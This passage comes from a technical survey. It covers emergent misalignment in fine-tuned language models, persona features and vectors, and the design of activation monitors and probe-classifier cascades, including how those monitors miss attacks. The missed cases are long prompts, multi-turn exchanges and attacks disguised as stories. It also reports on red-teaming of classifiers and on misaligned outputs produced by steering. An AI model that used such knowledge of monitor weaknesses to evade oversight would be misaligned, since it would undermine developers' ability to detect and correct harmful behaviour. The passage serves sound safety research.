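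*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how meaningful such quick recoveries are. In its experiments, a few good examples also seemed to erase misalignment, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the lengths were matched, the models could become misaligned again and recover again. Tests of re-alignment should therefore control for answer length, though the result doesn't show that length explains GPT-4o's recovery.

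### Restoring the helpful assistant

Features that become less active during bad training also matter. OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, numbers these features starting from #-1, which fell the most. Steering #-1 back up brought misalignment below 1 percent in all the misaligned models, with fewer than 1 percent of answers incoherent. No other feature among the 1,000 that fell the most worked as well.

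Feature #-1, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" feature, activates in web documents on practical explanations that sound much like ChatGPT usually does. In chats, it is most active at the end of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where it is also the most active feature in the autoencoder. The other helpful features include several for answering questions and giving advice.

Raising a toxic or sarcastic feature misaligns the original model, and lowering it corrects a misaligned one. Raising a helpful feature also corrects a misaligned model, but lowering it in the original model often has little effect on misalignment. Lowering feature #-1 made answers abstract and whimsical.

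A simple rule could produce this pattern. Let t be the activation along a toxic direction and a the activation along an assistant direction, and suppose the model misbehaves when

t > max(a, 0)

| Model | t | a | Misbehaves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 2 | No |
| Original, t raised by 3 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Original, a lowered by 5 | 0 | −3 | No |
| After bad training | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| After bad training, t lowered by 2 | 0 | 1 | No |
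| After bad training, a raised by 2 | 2 | 3 | No |

In this example, the mode depends on the balance between two variables, so neither is the switch on its own. The mode changes only when another character replaces the assistant. Similarly, when the model moved away from the default along the Assistant Axis, the prompt helped determine which character appeared.

Raising feature #-1 reduces misalignment, but this doesn't prove that the feature's fall caused it. Strongly steering a model toward practical explanations might override many kinds of bad behaviour, whatever their cause. Lowering the helpful features has only a weak effect, which suggests that their fall contributes only in combination with other changes, if at all.

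### Replications in open models

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B after training the models on bad medical advice. They compared activations at the last token before the reply, so the changes they found can't simply reflect harmful text the model had already written, as they might if activations were averaged over whole answers. One Llama feature responded to jailbreaks that ask for an evil character, and steering with it made the model propose causing a nuclear meltdown.

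They then removed ten such features from one layer of each model. Misalignment fell significantly but did not disappear. The same features had also become more active in models trained on good medical advice, though by a smaller amount, so fine-tuning itself accounts for part of the increase.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared models trained on bad advice with controls trained on good advice in the same field. They studied four open models in medicine, law and security. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play were more active in the misaligned models, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity were less active.

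They chose 126 features with relevant descriptions from those that had changed most, and steered the aligned models with each one. About a fifth of these features caused misalignment. The table compares the effect of the strongest feature in each model with the strongest effect of training on bad advice.

| Model | Misaligned answers with one feature raised | Misaligned answers after bad training |
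|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.6% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.3% | 24.6% |

One feature was thus enough to match or exceed the effect of training in three of the four models. These are the best results from many features and steering strengths, so they don't show what a typical feature does. In Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen, the chosen features caused misaligned answers 2.2 to 4.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 0.2 percent or less for random features from the same list of features with large changes, so steering strength alone can't explain the effect.

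As in GPT-4o, how much a feature changed during fine-tuning did not predict how well it steered the model. Vetter and colleagues also confirmed that restoring a suppressed feature can correct a model. In the Llama model trained on bad medical advice, raising a feature for the assistant's role cut misaligned answers from 22.9 to 1.7 percent. In the Gemma 2 model trained on the same kind of advice, raising a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut them from 27.5 to 1.3 percent.

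In Qwen and Gemma 2, the features that were best at causing misalignment did not reliably correct models trained on bad advice. Steering can therefore find a feature that causes misalignment even when training caused it mainly through a different mechanism.

### Which texts activate these features

If the features existed before fine-tuning, they presumably came from pre-training. Vetter and colleagues looked for the kind of text that might have formed them. For each of 23 features that could cause misalignment, they ranked one million web documents, spread evenly over 24 topics, by the feature's average activation. The models' own training data is not public, so the researchers used an open collection that is probably similar.

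The documents that most strongly activated some features described villains, domination and abuse, often on fan pages about fictional characters. Features related to sarcasm responded to mockery and irony on many topics, especially in blogs and opinion pieces. Removing openly harmful documents from the training data might therefore leave much of the text that activates these features.

Vetter and colleagues then trained models on the top 1,000 documents for each feature. This raised the matching feature in 21 of 23 cases. But human-written documents did not produce clear emergent misalignment, even after a language model had cleaned them up and added suitable questions. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6 percent, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32 percent of the time.

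Synthetic examples worked better. GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers inspired by the documents, and training Gemma 3 on 1,000 of these pairs raised its misalignment to 10.4 percent, with less than 10 percent of answers incoherent. Pairs based on random documents raised it to 4.0 percent. The subject matter and the form of the text therefore both make a difference. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character the model already knows to the assistant's role, which a story about a villain wouldn't do.

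None of this proves that the documents created the features. A feature may activate strongly on text about villains but have formed from other text. A direct test would be to pre-train a model without those documents and check whether the feature still appears.

### Persona vectors

The autoencoder method starts with thousands of unnamed features and asks what each one does. Persona vectors, introduced by Chen, Arditi and colleagues in 2025, start with a named trait, such as evil. Their method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains. The model answers questions under contrasting system prompts, for example one that tells it to be evil and one that tells it to be kind. The persona vector v is the difference in means between the two groups, pointing toward the trait. Besides steering with it, researchers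 can use it to measure the effect of training. If m₀ and m₁ are a model's average activations before and after fine-tuning, the shift toward the trait is

(m₁ − m₀) · v / |v|

Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning shifts models along such vectors and argued that this can account for emergent misalignment.

Developers can measure this shift only after training, but they would rather predict it from the data. The loss test on feature #10 is one way to do this. Wang and colleagues used the change in prediction error after steering to tell bad advice from good. The area under the precision-recall curve (maximum 1) was 0.82 for single examples and 0.91 when they averaged over 6,000 examples. The method needs no fine-tuning, but they developed it on the same kinds of data that it had to classify.

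Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, predicted which questions a fine-tuned model would answer badly. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 questions lay from the average training prompt:

distance = 1 − cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two activations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, questions closer to the training data received more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. They chose the best layer for each model and averaged the results over groups of up to 20 questions, which makes the relationship look stronger than it is for single questions.

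The effects of small changes to a question were harder to predict. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of test questions, which often changed how harmful the answers were. They compared this harmfulness with projections onto a misalignment direction, computed from the fine-tuned model much like a persona vector. The correlation was 0.69 in one model, 0.34 in another and −0.06 in the third. So a direction that steers a trait well may still predict individual answers poorly.

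### One switch or several features?

If a single persona switch caused emergent misalignment, removing it from a misaligned model should restore good behaviour. Nadaf tested this on Qwen2.5 14B. To find the persona variable, Nadaf had the original model read identical answers after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Because the answers were identical, any difference in the model's activations while reading them had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf kept the four main directions of difference in each of four fields. The four sets overlapped 657 times as much as random sets would, so the model already had a representation of reckless speakers, shared across fields, before any bad training.

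Blocking these directions throughout training on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking random directions left them at 27.5 percent. But the model also failed to learn the bad advice, so the intervention may have prevented misalignment by preventing that learning. Blocking the directions only after training removed just 36 percent of the misalignment. Unless this later intervention was too weak, the model needed the directions to acquire the misaligned behaviour but mostly didn't need them to produce it afterwards.

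Adding the directions to the original model caused it to give misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time, while adding a random vector had no such effect. This is strong evidence that the directions can cause the mode. Together with the incomplete removal, it suggests that several partly redundant variables control the mode, rather than one switch.

Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that several variables are involved. Raising the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more crimes but not state more falsehoods, whereas raising a sarcasm feature did produce falsehoods. Training on obviously wrong advice raised the sarcasm features, and training on subtly wrong advice raised one for understatement. The directions of the ten features are more similar to one another than those of random features are, but they are still distinct.

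The parts of the network that write to these directions also overlap only partly across fine-tuned models. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three versions of Qwen2.5 3B, one each on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. For each version, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each head moved the original model toward misalignment, and the same three heads were in the top five every time. Replacing the outputs of the top five with those of the original model cut misaligned answers from 50.7 to 12.5 percent in the finance model, but only from 38.9 to 22.9 percent in the medical one. Replacing the outputs of random heads had much less effect.

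Soligo and colleagues found similar misalignment directions in models trained on different kinds of bad advice. This supports another possibility, that any bad training strengthens a single direction for harmful content. Li and colleagues later found that the similarity depends on the format of the training data. In one Olmo model, the directions from bad medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the directions from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3 percent.

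This is good evidence against one universal direction for harm. It doesn't rule out the shared representation Nadaf found, which included code, because Nadaf measured the original model, while Li and colleagues measured models after fine-tuning. Different datasets could strengthen the same persona features in different proportions and also change other things.

Li and colleagues also argue against the persona explanation. Fine-tuning made models worse mainly on questions close to the training data, but an evil system prompt did not. The correlation between how much worse a model became on a question and the question's distance from the training data averaged −0.75 for fine-tuning and −0.08 for the evil prompt across four models, but in Olmo the two were almost the same, at −0.65 and −0.66. A persona feature could also produce the fine-tuning pattern if it became more active on questions that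 resembled the training data. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that fine-tuning makes a model equally evil on all questions, but not against persona features whose activation depends on the question.

Misaligned models do not always have a consistent character. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained versions of Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, but others behaved harmfully and described themselves as aligned AI systems.

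## Turning a switch into a monitor

A monitor only reads a variable, so the variable doesn't have to control the mode. Its value does have to differ reliably between responses that have changed mode and responses that haven't. It helps if the variable also passes the removal test, because a model that relies on the variable can't easily enter the mode without changing the variable's value.

### From a projection to an alarm

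Building a monitor takes five steps:

1. The developer chooses a layer and a direction d, using texts with and without the mode.
2. They run the model on normal traffic, meaning the requests it usually receives, and record the mean m and standard deviation s of the projection. Each new token then gets a standardised score, z = (h · d − m) / s.
3. They choose a rule that pools the scores of successive tokens into one running value.
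4. They set a threshold for that value.
5. They decide what an alarm triggers.

Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for a monitor is often not the best one for steering. Reading several layers can also help. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Anthropic trained on Claude Sonnet 4 to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The attack success rate was lowest, at about 1.4 percent, when the probe read every layer, and it rose as the probe read fewer layers.

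Training is harder when the labels apply to whole responses. Suppose two responses begin with the same 200 tokens of English, and then one of them slips into Chinese. Ordinary training pushes the probe toward a probability of 50 percent on the shared tokens, although they are normal English. Cunningham and colleagues had the same problem with conversations that turn harmful late. They multiplied the training error at each token t by the weight

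wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / τ)

where z̄ₜ is the probe's raw score averaged over the last 16 tokens, and τ is a constant, which they set to 1. If three successive averages are −3, −2 and 4, the weights are about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.997, so training hardly penalises the probe for treating the first two positions as harmless. This suits a detector of switches that have already happened. A detector meant to give advance warning would need labels that mark the last few tokens before the switch.

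The normal traffic in step 2 has to resemble the traffic the monitor will run on. For example, a persona monitor would need a separate m and s for each language, because the default Assistant's position on the English axis depends on the language.

A threshold that rarely flags a single ordinary token can still flag many ordinary responses, because each response contains many tokens. If scores on ordinary tokens were independent and followed a standard normal distribution, only 0.13 percent of tokens would score above 3, but 49 percent of 500-token responses would contain at least one such token. To keep false alarms to 1 percent of these responses, the threshold would have to be about 4.1. In practice, neighbouring tokens have correlated scores, and extreme scores may be more common than in a normal distribution, so developers have to set thresholds from recorded traffic.

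Cunningham and colleagues chose thresholds at which their classifiers refused 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Checking such a low rate requires a lot of traffic. Even 3,000 normal responses without an alarm would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below 0.1 percent.

Another approach is to assign a weight to each kind of error and choose the threshold with the lowest weighted error. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They gave a missed attack a weight of 5, a false alarm on a harmless security question 2, and a false alarm on ordinary traffic 50.

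The right weights depend on what the alarm triggers. It might save the response for review, send it to a more accurate classifier, steer the model back, restart the response or stop it. Lu and colleagues' activation capping is in effect a monitor whose alarm steers the model back, one token at a time. Many false alarms are acceptable if the action hardly affects the user, but not if it stops the response.

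### One token, a running mean or a cumulative sum

The simplest rule raises an alarm when a single token scores above the threshold. A running mean averages the last few scores first. A cumulative sum, a method from industrial quality control, adds up the evidence over time:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Each score above k raises the sum and each score below k lowers it, but the sum can't fall below zero. A long normal stretch therefore can't lower the sum so far that it hides a later change.

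In the trace below, the model starts to change mode at token 7, and the high score at token 3 is a chance spike. The single-token rule raises an alarm when a score exceeds 4, the averaging rule when the mean of the last four scores exceeds 2, and the cumulative-sum rule, with k = 1, when the sum exceeds 4.5. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, each rule would give a false alarm about once in 30,000 to 40,000 tokens.

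| Token | Score z | Mean of last four | Cumulative sum S | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | – | 0 | |
| 2 | −0.5 | – | 0 | |
| 3 | 4.2 | – | 3.2 | Single token |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 2.3 | |
| 5 | −0.6 | 0.80 | 0.7 | |
| 6 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0 | |
| 7 | 2.1 | 0.48 | 1.1 | |
| 8 | 2.8 | 1.15 | 2.9 | |
| 9 | 1.9 | 1.78 | 3.8 | |
| 10 | 2.6 | 2.35 | 5.4 | Mean and sum |

The single-token rule raises a false alarm at the spike and misses the real change. The running mean and the sum both avoid the false alarm and detect the change at its fourth token. The sum can also detect weaker changes that the running mean misses. If every token scored 1.5, the running mean would stay at 1.5 and never raise an alarm, while the sum would grow by 0.5 per token and pass 4.5 at the tenth.

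The constant k sets how large a lasting change must be to count. If scores average 0 in the normal mode and δ in the new one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, a token with score z changes the log-odds in favour of the new mode by δ(z − δ/2). The sum is therefore most efficient with k = δ/2, so k = 1 suits a shift of 2. However, any lasting shift above k eventually raises an alarm, whatever its cause. An English essay on Chinese poetry would raise a false alarm if it kept the Chinese feature's average score even slightly above k for long enough.

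Pooling also shortens the lead time. Deng and colleagues saw the average Chinese feature rise over the tokens before a slip, but a rule that needs four tokens of evidence can't warn of a slip if the rise begins only two tokens before it.

Many deployed monitors use a variant of the running mean, the exponential moving average:

Eₜ = αzₜ + (1 − α)Eₜ₋₁

An exponential average gives recent tokens more weight and, like the cumulative sum, needs only one stored number per response. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe with a 16-token window, but for this reason they switched to the exponential average when running it.

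A monitor could also update once per sentence. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, tracked the last-layer activations of eight models across about 40,000 sentence-to-sentence steps. Changes between tokens were mostly small and reflected syntax, while changes between sentences were orders of magnitude larger. They modelled the activations as switching among four hidden regimes, each with its own typical movement. This explained about 68 percent of the variance in the next state, compared with 51 percent with a single regime.

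A model of this kind can estimate the probability of each regime after every sentence, and that estimate could replace the running sum. But Carson and Reisizadeh found the regimes by clustering and interpreted them afterwards as phases of reasoning, so a regime change isn't necessarily a change of mode. A warning at the end of a sentence would also come too late for most language slips.

### What a monitor costs

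The model has already computed its activations, so a monitor adds only the computation needed to read them. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, one projection takes 4,096 multiplications and almost as many additions, or about 8,000 operations per token. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or about 16 billion for a model with 8 billion parameters.

| What runs at each token | Operations | Share of the 8-billion-parameter model's cost |
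|---|---|---|
| One direction at one layer | 8,192 | 0.00005% |
| One direction at each of 32 layers | 262,144 | 0.0016% |
| All 65,536 features of one sparse autoencoder | 537 million | 3.4% |
| A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 50% |

Reading one feature doesn't always require computing the other 65,535. A feature's pre-activation is the dot product of the activation with one row of the encoder matrix W₁, plus a constant, so it takes about as much compute as any other projection. That row usually differs from the feature's direction in W₂, which is used for steering.

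A monitor can check whether a single feature is active without computing the others if the autoencoder uses ReLU or JumpReLU. In a ReLU autoencoder, a feature is active if its pre-activation is above zero. In a JumpReLU autoencoder, such as those released for Gemma 2, it is active if its pre-activation is above a fixed threshold specific to that feature. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k highest values at each token, so a feature with a pre-activation of 3 is active if the kth highest value is 2.5 but not if it is 3.5. A monitor for a TopK feature therefore has to compute all the features, or ignore the cut-off and set its own threshold on the pre-activation.

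Training a monitor can take far more computing resources than running it. Kramár and colleagues had to classify some prompts of around 900,000 tokens, whose stored activations didn't fit in their processors' memory. Including such prompts in the training data made training take 22 times as many resources.

### How many alarms are right

Unintended switches are rare, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. For example, if 0.74 percent of responses contain one, a detector that catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other responses will produce more false alarms than true ones. That rate is within the range of 0.05 to 3.45 percent that Deng and colleagues measured after ordinary fine-tuning.

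Out of 100,000 responses, 740 contain a switch, and the detector catches 703 of them. It also raises about 993 false alarms on the other 99,260. Only 703 of its 1,696 alarms are right, or about four in ten. In general, if π is the share of responses with a switch, r the share of switches that the detector catches and f its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

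| Responses with a switch | Alarms that are right, f = 1% | Alarms that are right, f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5% | 32% |
| 0.74% | 41% | 88% |
| 3.45% | 77% | 97% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more than catching the last few switches. If 0.74 percent of responses are affected and the false-alarm rate is 1 percent, raising r, the share of switches caught, from 95 to 100 percent would raise the share of alarms that are correct only from 41 to 43 percent. The 1 percent rate is an assumption, since neither *SASFT* nor *Qwen-Scope* gives a false-alarm rate.

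For language, it may not matter that most alarms are wrong. If an alarm only makes the software check the next few tokens for Chinese characters, a thousand false alarms take almost no computation. But if each alarm restarts the response, a thousand false alarms would annoy users more than the 740 slips.

### What the text already shows

A program can recognise the language of a text without looking inside the model, and a common tool for this is fastText, a small and fast text classifier. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, compared fastText with a detector built from autoencoder features.

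Andrylie and colleagues' method, SAE-LAPE, selects features that are active often in one language and much less often in others. A feature qualifies if, in some language, it is active on more than 10 percent of tokens and in at least 98 percent of examples, and if it is active less than half as often in every other language. In Llama 3.2 1B, 540 of about two million features qualified. To classify a text, they counted how many times each language's features were active across all tokens and layers, and chose the language with the highest count.

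On texts in 15 languages, the Llama version did slightly worse than fastText. The Gemma 2 2B version correctly identified 92.4 percent of texts, compared with 98.3 percent for fastText. Almost all of that gap comes from English, where the features identified only 9.8 percent of texts. In the other 14 languages, they identified 98.3 percent on average, compared with 98.1 percent for fastText. The Gemma 2 9B version identified no English texts.

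This would be a serious fault in a monitor for English answers. Only 60 percent of the texts that the 2B version labelled Italian were Italian, and most of the rest must have been English, because the other languages were rarely misclassified. Andrylie and colleagues think the method favours languages with more features, and English had the fewest. They describe a similar error in Llama, which has 13 German features and 26 Russian ones. A German sentence about the chess player Olga Girya, which also gave her name in Cyrillic, was classified as Russian. Standardising each language's count on normal traffic might reduce this bias, since a few active Italian features would then be treated as normal for English.

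The full detector also takes several times as much computation as running the model. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers with 131,072 features each, and computing them all takes about 8.6 billion operations per token. Computing only the 540 selected pre-activations would take about 2.2 million, but the detector would need new thresholds because these are TopK autoencoders. fastText is the better choice for identifying the language of a finished text. The features' advantage is that they show which tokens and patterns led to the decision.

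A language monitor can give earlier warning of a switch, but this may be worth little when the languages use different scripts. The software can inspect each token before the user sees it, discard a Chinese one and choose another. To be useful, an activation monitor has to raise its alarm before that token and outperform another simple signal, the total probability that the model gives to Chinese tokens, which is available at every step. The case for an activation monitor is stronger when the languages share an alphabet. A text classifier may need several words to tell Spanish from Portuguese, while the activations may already differ at the first word.

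Code is also easy to recognise in the text, and a tool call starts with its own special token. A monitor would be useful here mainly if it could stop an unwanted action before the model writes the call.

Role and persona leave fewer visible signs. A webpage with a planted command looks the same however the model interprets it, but a role probe can measure that interpretation before the agent writes anything. Persona readings can also reveal changes that tests of the output miss, as feature #10 did in GPT-4o. Position on the Assistant Axis is a less precise indicator, because a model far from the Assistant doesn't always give harmful answers.

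These readings still have to outperform a classifier that uses only the text. Balp-Straffon and colleagues and Jalal-Kamali both found that a model's activations predicted its upcoming choice better than predictors without access to them, but neither measured false alarms on ordinary traffic.

### Monitors in production

The best-documented monitors in production screen for harmful requests and answers. Probes use less compute than large classifiers but are less accurate, so developers combine the two in a cascade. The probe runs on everything, and the classifier runs only on what the probe flags.

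Cunningham and colleagues ran such a system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, in a "shadow deployment" that recorded its decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The final score weighted the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The system flagged 0.05 percent of queries, or about 1 in 110 of those the probe escalated.

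Most of the savings follow from simple arithmetic. Suppose the Haiku classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange. An earlier cascade first ran a smaller language model that used a third as much, then passed about 10 percent of traffic to the Haiku classifier, for a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The probe uses almost no compute, so the new system needs only about 0.055 units, an eighth as much as the earlier cascade. Cunningham and colleagues report that the new system uses about 40 times less compute than running a single large classifier on every exchange.

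False alarms affected at most 0.05 percent of traffic, since the flagged queries include any real attacks. The share of alarms that were correct is unknown, because nobody knows how many attacks the traffic contained. Anthropic also had people try to get past the system, and they made roughly 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours. They found one serious weakness, and no method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. The previous generation had 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts, which is a higher rate, but one weakness is too few to estimate the new system's rate precisely.

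Besides saving money, the probe did almost as well as the Haiku classifier on about 7,000 recorded attempts to get past the safeguards, and averaging the two worked better than either alone. Their errors overlapped less than those of two text classifiers, which suggests that the activations contain signals the text classifiers miss. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

Tests by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind show that a probe's performance depends heavily on pooling. They trained probes only on short prompts, tested them on several kinds of traffic, and compared them with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier.

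| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | False alarms, harmless security conversations | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed attacks, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Linear probe, highest exponential average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 75.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 11.5% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
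| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 19.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

The mean fails on long prompts because it dilutes the attack. If a 100-token attack raises the score by 10 at each token, the mean over 900,000 tokens rises by only about 0.001. The highest exponential average keeps the attack visible, but on a long harmless prompt it has hundreds of thousands of chances to exceed the threshold. This rule also flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations about security, so with this rule the probe largely detected the topic.

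The selected probe applies a small neural network to each activation to produce a score. It then averages the scores within windows of ten tokens, giving more weight to the tokens it has learned to treat as important, and uses the highest average. This design solved most of the problem with long prompts, even though the training data had no long examples. But the probe missed 42 percent of attacks that another model had disguised as stories, while Flash missed 21 percent.

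On its own, the selected probe would raise too many false alarms. If 1 prompt in 10,000 were an attack, only about 1 alarm in 80 would be correct, even though the probe catches 91 percent of short attacks. Kramár and colleagues used the probe alone for clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to Flash. Sending about 8 percent of prompts to Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone, and one version of this combination beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Most of the confidence intervals overlapped, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. Google has since deployed probes informed by this work in the public versions of Gemini.

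The Anthropic probe tracks a kind of harm in the whole exchange, and the Google probe tracks a kind of harmful request in the prompt. OpenAI uses a similar cascade. As Cunningham and colleagues describe it, a fast text classifier first checks whether the content relates to biology, and a second system then judges whether it is dangerous. None of these systems tracks a mode such as a language, a role or a character. A probe trained on labelled harm can work without anyone knowing whether the model relies on the direction it reads, so its success is little evidence about mode switches. It does show that reading activations at every token is practical for a model with heavy traffic.

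Developers increasingly want monitors for misbehaviour that the text doesn't reveal. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says Anthropic's interpretability team is now prioritising this work because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's report that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey thinks this trend makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly.

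## Where such a monitor fails

### Labels taken from the strongest examples

A developer who monitors an autoencoder feature relies on its name to interpret the alarms. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most, then check the name by steering with the feature at one typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) show in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that testing a feature at only one strength can miss much of what it does. They varied the strength in both directions, steered with several features at once, and compared the results with random directions.

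One of their features, in Gemma 2 2B, was labeled "AI self-disclaimer". They asked the model questions such as "What's a question that fascinates you?", and 97.2 percent of its answers contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that an AI has no feelings. Steering at a strength of −200, about a quarter of the length of a typical residual vector, cut this to 61.1 percent. It also raised the share of answers written in a collective "we" voice from 5.6 to 100 percent, an effect the label doesn't cover. Each percentage comes from 36 answers.

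The steered text was fluent. The standard check for loops and very short answers found no faults, and the vocabulary was almost as varied as before. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same check missed degraded text. Steering with a similarly labelled feature replaced many disclaimers with a contemplative voice, but the vocabulary was less than half as varied as usual, and 84 of 96 answers repeated phrases or used few different words. A screen of the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no further clean example, because steering strong enough to change Qwen's style also degraded its text, so it is unclear how common such features are.

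A feature's label also doesn't show what the feature does in combination with others. The Qwen disclaimer feature and two others, labelled "philosophy of mind" and "wonder/cosmos", each seemed to steer the same philosophical content when used alone. Suppressing any one of them left a recipe for tomato soup intact, but suppressing all three turned 4 of 12 recipes into templates filled with meaningless codes. With random directions of matched size, this happened in only 2 of 400 recipes.

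A persona vector can have the opposite effect to the one its name suggests. In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues studied models prone to emergent misalignment. Removing an "evil" vector raised the misalignment rate above 40 percent, and amplifying it cut the rate below 3 percent. This may be because the models use this vector to recognise and avoid harmful behaviour.

A feature that has unexpected effects under steering can still be a good detector, and the Gemma feature may respond reliably to disclaimers. But a developer who took a low value as a sign that the model had stopped presenting itself as an AI could be wrong, because 61 percent of the steered answers still contained a disclaimer. The monitor would also have to read the pre-activation, because the cut-off hides such low values.

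Steering at many strengths is the best available check on what a feature controls. To use the feature as a monitor, developers also need to read texts from across its full range of values, including low ones, and count how many match the label.

### New kinds of text

A probe with the right label can still fail on text unlike its training data. Kramár and colleagues tested an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. After training on short prompts, it missed 10 percent of short requests for help with cyberattacks but 88 percent of long ones. Adding long prompts to the training data cut the miss rate on long requests to 1.3 percent, but false alarms on ordinary long prompts rose from 0 to 1.2 percent.

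Training on long prompts helped much less with other kinds of variation. The share of missed attacks fell only from 36 to 29 percent in multi-turn conversations, and from 43 to 36 percent when another model had disguised the attacks as stories.

Changing the language has a less consistent effect. Most studies measure this effect by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) trained detectors of false answers on English and tested them on other languages. On questions about capitals, one detector lost more than 19 percent of its AUROC in German, 26 percent in Bengali, 29 percent in Hindi and 34 percent in Urdu. A 34 percent loss would take a detector from 0.75 to about chance. When trained on all the languages together, the detector came within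 three points of detectors trained on the test language.

The loss was much smaller in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026), which used probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly. Probes trained on English had an average AUROC of 0.697 in nine other languages, 4.9 points below probes trained on the test language. Spreading the same amount of training data over ten languages reduced the gap to 2.2 points. *Shared Doubt* (2026) found that a confidence probe trained on French generally did worse in languages more distant from French, although in some settings it matched a probe trained on the test language.

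These studies measure how well a probe ranks examples, but an alarm also needs a threshold, which may not carry over either. For example, Yoo and colleagues found that the English floor on the Assistant Axis was too high in all 30 other languages they tested.

Developers may be able to predict some of these problems. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) measured the overlap between autoencoder directions for safety and for language identity, using only the autoencoder's weights. The overlap varied substantially between models and predicted how much a safety intervention would disturb the output language. A large overlap would probably also make a monitor's score depend on the language.

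A probe can also depend on the topic, which an ordinary test set may not reveal. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), a probe predicted how much Gemma 3 27B preferred various tasks. The researchers removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this several times. On familiar topics, the later probes predicted preferences almost as well as the original. On topics missing from the training data, only the original direction still predicted them well. Leaving one topic out of training at a time is therefore a simple way to check whether a monitor has learned the mode or a set of topics.

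A monitor can fail when one name covers several different patterns. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, in two Llama models. The datasets fell into two clusters, and probes trained on one cluster worked well within it but poorly on the other. A developer who tested a probe only on the cluster it was trained on would overestimate its accuracy.

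No one seems to have published a measurement of how much accuracy a probe trained on chats loses on agent transcripts, which contain tool calls, program output and many more steps. *AgentDecept* (2026) trains probes for three kinds of deception directly on agent transcripts. Because real examples of concealment and equivocation were scarce, another model wrote more. The probes read the activations of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processes complete transcripts. This is useful for reviewing an agent's work, but it doesn't test a monitor that runs while the agent is deciding what to do.

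### When the model changes

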